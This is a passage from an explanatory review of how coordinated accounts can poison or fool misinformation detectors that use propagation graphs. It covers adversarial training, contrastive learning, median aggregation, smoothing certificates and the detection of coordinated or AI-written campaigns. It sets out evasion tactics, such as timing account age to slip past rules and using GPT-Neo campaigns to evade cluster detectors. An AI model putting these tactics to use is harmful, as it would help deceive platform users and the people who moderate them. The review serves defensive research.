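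Attacks on true stories are different because correct labels help the operator. Suppose bots boost 40 more of the 100 true stories in the earlier example to make them look false. Fact-checkers rate all 40 true, and the platform retrains its detector on those labels. Bots have now shared 80 percent of the false stories and 50 percent of the true ones, so their presence multiplies the odds that a story is false by 1.6 instead of 8. If bots then share a hoax whose wording suggests 4 to 1 odds that it is true, the original detector would have labeled it false, but the retrained one would label it true. A campaign to discredit accurate reporting could therefore make later hoaxes harder to detect, even unintentionally.

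The risk is greater if a platform trains on the detector's own labels to save money. A false story that evaded the detector would then enter the training data labeled as true, and an outsider would gain some of the control over labels that fact-checking normally prevents.

Deleting suspended accounts before retraining removes some of the poisoned data, but the detector would then learn from cascades without those accounts and have to classify new stories while similar accounts were still active.

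### Old data and missing accounts

In the public benchmarks, the accounts most relevant to a test of poisoning are among the most likely to have incomplete or misleading data. Twitter15 and Twitter16 came without profile information, so Huang, Lv and colleagues had to download it from Twitter years after the posts appeared. Accounts that Twitter had suspended by then would have had no profile to download. UPFD fills such gaps with other users' tweets.

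Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, so researchers can no longer easily replace the existing benchmarks. They can still simulate poisoning by adding shares to the stored cascades before training and leaving the labels unchanged. This test could measure how many manipulated stories it takes to change the rule a detector learns. It could not show how often today's campaigns produce that many, because the benchmarks stop years before the AI-run networks of 2026.

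## Whether defences hold

No defence proposed for detectors that use a story's spread has clearly passed an adaptive test, in which the attacker knows about the defence and can plan a new attack against it. A test without such an attacker is not convincing. For example, a platform might ignore shares from accounts less than a month old. If researchers test this rule by replaying an old campaign that used week-old accounts, it will seem to work perfectly, but an operator who knew the rule would wait until the accounts were old enough.

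Defences also have costs. Some make a detector less accurate on ordinary stories, and others delay the verdict or penalise honest users.

### Training on attacked graphs

In adversarial training, a detector learns from examples that an attack has altered. Zeng and colleagues first trained their attack program against ordinary detectors. The program then added shares of each target story from the accounts it controlled, and the researchers kept all these shares in the user-post graph. Finally, they continued training the detectors on this altered graph with the correct labels, so that the detectors could learn that a false story may have sharers with good records.

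Zeng and colleagues report that this improved robustness by 41.54 percent on average. The figure is based on the probability that a detector assigns to the label "false", not on the number of stories it gets right. For example, suppose an attack lowers the average probability for false stories from 90 to 40 percent before retraining, but only from 90 to 61 percent afterward. The drop shrinks from 50 points to 29, a reduction of 42 percent.

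The table gives the average probabilities, in percent, for false Gossipcop stories. The last column covers three older attacks.

| Detector | No attack | Zeng and colleagues' attack | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 93.1 | 56.4 | 63.0–76.3 |
| GCN | 90.4 | 60.5 | 64.1–68.4 |
| GraphSAGE | 91.8 | 61.8 | 65.3–75.4 |
| Bi-GCN | 83.9 | 53.7 | 61.4–65.1 |
| GCAN | 87.3 | 56.2 | 58.2–71.6 |

The researchers don't label these figures as coming from the retrained detectors, but the figures under attack almost certainly do. Before retraining, the same attack made the GCN misclassify 87 percent of false Gossipcop stories. Assuming the usual cut-off, it gave each of those stories a probability of being false below 50 percent. Even if it gave the other 13 percent a probability of 100 percent, the average could not exceed 56.5 percent, but the table gives 60.5 percent.

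Even after retraining, the attack lowered the average probability by 30 to 37 points. The averages don't show how many stories escaped detection. If the detector gives five false stories a 95, 95, 30, 30 and 30 percent probability of being false, the average is 56 percent, but the detector misses three of them.

It is unclear whether this was an adaptive test, because Zeng and colleagues don't say whether the attack program learned again from the retrained detectors or reused what it had learned from the old ones. If it reused its old methods, the detectors had already trained on the attack they faced. The researchers also don't describe a separate set of stories for testing the defence, so the correct labels of the test stories may have been in the detectors' training data. The three older attacks did less damage even though the detectors hadn't trained on examples from them, but most of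 these attacks had also been weaker before retraining.

The results cover only false stories, so they don't show whether defended detectors raise more false alarms. A detector that has learned to discount reputable sharers may also label a true story false if it has the same kind of audience. A detector would also look more robust in this test if it simply labelled more stories false.

GACL (2022), an earlier rumour detector, also used adversarial training, but *RumorGuard* (Xia and Jia, 2026) describes its purpose as resisting noise in the content of posts. In Cui and Jia's comparison, GACL's accuracy was within about one percentage point of Bi-GCN's on all four collections, so adversarial training seems to have done little harm to accuracy on ordinary data. Neither paper tests GACL against coordinated accounts.

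### Learning from damaged trees

Another approach tries to make a detector less dependent on any particular reply or link. During training, the program makes two damaged copies of each propagation tree, for instance by deleting some posts and links. It then trains the network to produce similar lists of numbers for two copies of the same tree, and different lists for copies of different trees. This is contrastive learning. One common form of the objective, which Xia and Jia use in part of their method, is

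$$\ell=-\log\frac{e^{s^{+}/\tau}}{e^{s^{+}/\tau}+\sum e^{s^{-}/\tau}}$$

Here *s*<sup>+</sup> is the similarity between two copies that should match, and each *s*<sup>−</sup> is the similarity between two that should not. The constant τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. With τ at 0.5 and a single non-matching copy, the loss is 0.69 if both similarities are 0.5, and 0.18 if the matching pair has a similarity of 0.9 and the non-matching pair 0.1. Training adds this loss to the ordinary penalty for wrong verdicts.

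Deleting posts at random can remove the most informative part of a discussion. Cui and Jia's detector, RAGCL, therefore gives each post an importance score, which is higher for posts that drew long discussions. It deletes post *v* with probability

$$p_v=\frac{s_{\max}-s_v}{s_{\max}-\bar{s}}\;p$$

In this formula, *s<sub>v</sub>* is the logarithm of the importance score, *s*<sub>max</sub> and *s̄* are the highest and average values of *s<sub>v</sub>* in the tree, and *p* sets the overall rate of deletion. Suppose a tree has an original post and three unanswered replies, all with an importance score of 1, and one busy reply with a score of 8. If *p* is 0.2, RAGCL deletes each unanswered reply with a probability of 25 percent and never deletes the busy one. It always keeps the original post.

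Cui and Jia compared this with random damage and with ordinary training. In the table, damage means deleting some posts and blanking the features of others, and accuracies are in percent.

| Training | Weibo | DRWeibo | Twitter15 | Twitter16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No damaged copies | 92.7 | 84.4 | 82.2 | 84.6 |
| Random damage | 94.0 | 86.1 | 83.7 | 86.5 |
| Damage guided by importance | 95.3 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 89.6 |

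This defence improves accuracy on ordinary data. Cui and Jia also removed increasing proportions of the unanswered direct replies and classified the remaining trees with Bi-GCN. Bi-GCN's accuracy stayed steady or rose slightly, so these replies seem to add little.

Xia and Jia's RumorGuard learns which posts matter instead of using a fixed rule. A small network scores every post, and the program uses the scores to draw two copies with mostly important posts and one with mostly unimportant posts. Training brings the first two together and pushes the third away. When RumorGuard classifies a story, it also multiplies each post's list of numbers by the post's score, so low-scoring posts count for less.

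RumorGuard was more accurate than every rival on five collections. Its lead over the next best detector ranged from 0.5 points on Twitter15 to 2.6 on Politifact. Leads this small depend on how researchers set up the comparison. Bi-GCN, for example, was 94.2 percent accurate on Weibo in Cui and Jia's tests and 89.6 percent in Xia and Jia's. The Politifact result also seems fragile. RumorGuard reached 92.0 percent, but removing either of its two contrastive losses cut that to 82.2 percent, below Bi-GCN's 87.9. Xia and Jia attribute the drop to overfitting on a small collection.

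The main drawback is delay. RumorGuard and the detectors it was compared with were all relatively inaccurate at publication, when they had only the original post, and improved as comments arrived. On Twitter16, several of the other detectors became slightly worse after 12 hours, perhaps because later comments were less relevant, while RumorGuard remained stable.

Both papers call their methods robust, meaning that they tolerate noise such as irrelevant or missing replies. Unlike noise, an attacker deliberately looks for the additions that do the most damage. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, doubling the audience of false Politifact stories with randomly chosen accounts barely affected Bi-GCN, but a planned attack of the same size fooled it on most of those stories. Bi-GCN already deletes random edges during training, so training on random damage is clearly not enough to stop an attacker.

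Deleting posts during training teaches a detector to work with less evidence, but coordinated accounts add misleading evidence. RAGCL and RumorGuard might still do better than Bi-GCN under attack, because they learn to focus on informative posts. However, coordinated accounts could raise the importance of their posts by replying to one another and writing relevant comments, which neither paper tests.

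### Medians and guarantees

A detector can also limit how much information from neighbouring nodes can change the result. A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values before averaging the rest, and a median keeps only the middle value. Chen and colleagues and Geisler and colleagues developed similar replacements for averaging, designed for graphs in general.

For example, a false story might have nine ordinary sharers whose suspicion scores run from 0.2 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. The detector calls the story false if the combined score is above zero. An attacker then adds accounts that each score −1. The trimmed mean here discards the top and bottom quarters of the scores, rounded down to whole accounts.

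| Added accounts | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 6 | −0.04 | −0.03 | 0.30 |
| 9 | −0.20 | −0.30 | −0.40 |

The trimmed mean works well until the added accounts outnumber those it discards from the bottom. The median keeps the verdict correct until there are as many added accounts as ordinary ones, and then fails badly. Zhu and colleagues let their attacker add exactly that many. A median would be more useful against a small group of accounts trying to influence a popular story.

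This protection holds even if an attacker knows about the median, since they still need the same number of accounts. But the example uses one score per sharer. A GNN combines hundreds of values and then transforms them, so many small shifts within the ordinary range could still change its classification.

Ignoring extreme values also reduces accuracy, because some of them are useful. If three of nine sharers regularly spread hoaxes and score 0.9, while the other six score −0.1, the mean is 0.23 and the detector labels the story false. The median is −0.1, so a detector using it would label the story true even without an attack.

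A certificate is a stronger protection, a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a particular verdict, even if the attacker knows everything about the detector. Researchers often produce one by randomised smoothing. In a simple version that guards against added accounts, the platform makes many copies of a story's record and deletes each sharer from each copy with probability *q*. It then runs the detector on every copy and adopts the most common verdict.

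If an attacker adds *r* accounts, a copy loses all of them with probability *q<sup>r</sup>*. The detector then sees what it could have seen without the attack. Let *P* be the proportion of copies that it would call false without the attack. Deleting the added accounts doesn't depend on which ordinary accounts remain, so the proportion under attack is at least *Pq<sup>r</sup>*, and the verdict cannot change as long as

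$$P\,q^{r}>\tfrac12$$

If *P* is 95 percent and *q* is 90 percent, this guarantees the verdict against six added accounts but not seven. For a story with 130 sharers, the detector would have to reach that 95 percent while seeing only about 13 of them in each copy. To guarantee the verdict against 130 added accounts, the platform would have to delete each sharer with a probability of about 99.5 percent. The average copy would then contain less than one ordinary sharer, so the detector would have almost no information about the spread.

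More refined methods can give better guarantees. *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation* (2020) addresses changes to a graph's structure, and *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (2020) covers graphs and images. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023) is the closest match to added accounts because it addresses attacks that inject new nodes. Nobody seems to have published a certificate for a rumour detector, so the number of coordinated accounts such a detector could withstand is unknown.

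Smoothing also takes more computing time, because the platform has to run the detector on many copies of each story. The platform estimates *P* from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds with high confidence but not certainty.

### Finding coordinated accounts first

A platform can look for coordinated accounts and give their shares less weight, instead of changing the detector. It doesn't have to find all of them. In the earlier example, eight accounts at −0.8 outweighed ten ordinary sharers at +0.6. If the platform found five of the eight and ignored their shares, the average would be +0.28 and the detector would again classify the story as false.

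A common method, which Cinelli and colleagues used for the UK election, links accounts with similar retweets and keeps only the strongest 1 percent of those links.

That cut-off ranks pairs of accounts but does not establish that any of them coordinated, since the top 1 percent of edges would connect some accounts even in a month with no campaign. The similarity score is also unreliable for accounts with little activity. If two strangers have each retweeted only one post, and it is the same post, their cosine similarity is exactly 1, however popular the post is. A platform therefore has to wait until accounts have shared enough to be worth comparing. The UK data covered a month of tweets, while the data-centre accounts that Linvill examined had posted only two or three times each. This makes the defence better suited to catching accounts reused for many stories than disposable ones.

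Honest people also coordinate. Cinelli and colleagues point out that activists can act together without misrepresenting who they are, and that one person with a fake account can deceive others without coordinating. Fans who promote a singer together are usually harmless, but trolls who harass someone together are harmful. Researchers have been much less successful at telling harmful groups from harmless ones than at detecting coordination. According to Cinelli and colleagues, some researchers always treat exceptionally high coordination as malicious, while others also check whether the group spreads propaganda.

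If deceptive accounts are rare, even an accurate method can flag more honest accounts than deceptive ones. Suppose 1,000 of 200,000 accounts belong to deceptive campaigns. A method that finds 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others would flag 900 deceptive accounts and 1,990 honest ones. About 69 percent of the flagged accounts would be honest.

Discounting an honest user's shares is less harmful than suspending the user, but it can still weaken the detector. Suppose a true story has 30 sharers, and 20 belong to a campaign group whose members usually share accurate reports. If the platform ignores those 20, only ten remain to offset an attacker's accounts. If the detector simply averages the sharers' scores, and the remaining ten have the same average score as the original 30, the attacker would need only a third as many accounts to make the story look false. Members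 of such groups also tend to share the same stories, so these errors would mostly affect stories about the causes they support.

Identifying bots does not solve this problem, because people can coordinate without automation. Cinelli and colleagues cite studies that found little or no correlation between coordination and automation. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *RoBCTRL* that attacks have also fooled GNN-based bot detectors in tests.

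### Finding campaigns written by AI

Text can reveal coordination that shared retweets do not, especially when accounts write their own posts. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) combines evidence from many messages instead of relying on one. Grimme inserted GPT-written messages into streams of real posts and tested how well several classifiers could recognise them. The best classifier was based on the language model RoBERTa. Grimme grouped its results by user, time and topic, and recovered clear patterns from the synthetic campaigns.

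Grouping helps because a weak signal can become strong when repeated. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 5 percent of human posts. In a group of 20 human posts, it would flag one on average, so a single flag means little. If its errors were independent, the chance of it flagging at least six would be about 1 in 3,000. But errors are often related, for example when many people copy the same press release, so a platform cannot rely on that figure.

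Grimme also applied the method to posts about the 2024 US presidential election and found increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity. The synthetic campaigns are a firmer test because he knows which messages he inserted. No complete list of real campaigns exists for the election data, so it is unclear how many the method missed or how many ordinary groups it flagged.

An operator can also adapt a campaign to the conversation around it. *Artificial Social Media Campaign Creation for Benchmarking and Challenging Detection Approaches*, an earlier paper by Pohl, Assenmacher, Grimme and colleagues, used the freely available model GPT-Neo to create campaigns that fitted the surrounding stream of posts. These campaigns evaded leading methods that look for clusters of similar messages. The result concerns older detectors, not Grimme's new method, but it shows why success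 against a fixed synthetic campaign is not enough evidence that a defence holds.

Detecting AI-written text also risks penalising people who use AI to translate or edit their own posts. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024), a study of activity before the US election, used a text detector with a precision of 87 to 97 percent on its validation data, so 3 to 13 of every 100 posts it flagged there were not AI-written. The researchers favoured precision to avoid misclassifying legitimate users, which generally means missing more AI-written posts. Precision would be lower on a platform where AI-written posts were rarer than in the validation data.

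These methods look for artificial writing or coordination, neither of which makes a story false. A platform could use the results to decide how much weight to give the accounts that shared a story, but it would still need other evidence to judge whether the story is true.

### Adding text and account history

Combining diffusion with other evidence has not always protected detectors, even though added shares cannot change an article's text. Many of the detectors that attacks have fooled already combine them, including MAVS and the ones that Zeng and colleagues attacked, whose user-post graph included numerical summaries of each story's text and of each user's past posts.

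How safe a detector that combines text and spread is depends on how it weighs the two. Suppose an article's text gives odds of 4 to 1 that it is false, and its spread gives odds of 3 to 1. If the two are independent, the combined odds are 12 to 1. If added shares then change the odds from the spread to 1 to 5, the combined odds fall to 0.8 to 1, and the detector labels the story true although the text has not changed.

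A platform could limit how much a story's spread can change the verdict. If the spread could multiply or divide the odds by at most 3, the attack would lower the odds that the story is false only to 1.33 to 1, and the detector would still call it false. But the limit would also apply to genuine evidence. For example, the text of a well-written hoax might suggest odds of 4 to 1 that it is true, while its spread among real users suggests odds of 10 to 1 that it is false. The combined odds that the hoax is false would be 2.5 to 1 without the limit but only 0.75 to 1 with it, so the detector would miss the hoax.

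*Rumor Detection with A Novel Graph Neural Network Approach* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that combines several kinds of evidence. One graph convolutional network processes a graph of users and posts, and another processes the propagation tree. The detector also uses the text of posts and replies and details from users' profiles, including account creation dates. Liu and colleagues reason that operators often create many accounts within a short period to save on upkeep, so creation dates could help identify those accounts.

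The combined detector was 86.0 percent accurate on Twitter15 and 85.3 percent on Twitter16, about three points better than Bi-GCN on each. Liu and colleagues claim that it is also more robust, and that attackers would need a lot of resources to change how users are connected. They describe simulated attacks that add links, comments or both, but report no results from them, so the claim is unsupported in the paper. They included only users who had interacted with at least two posts, which leaves out accounts that appear once and disappear.

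Platforms could make an attack harder by checking how each account behaved before it shared the story. This history is available immediately, whereas a propagation tree takes hours to grow. But a short history may belong to a new bot or to a person who has just joined, so a detector that penalises short histories would produce more false alarms about stories that spread mainly among new users.

Old accounts aren't necessarily trustworthy either. An operator with enough time could build convincing histories, like those in the tests by Wang and colleagues and by Zeng and colleagues. A fair test of a combined detector would let the attacker change the text, the account histories and the shares together, and would measure the resources each change takes. None of the evaluations described here does this.
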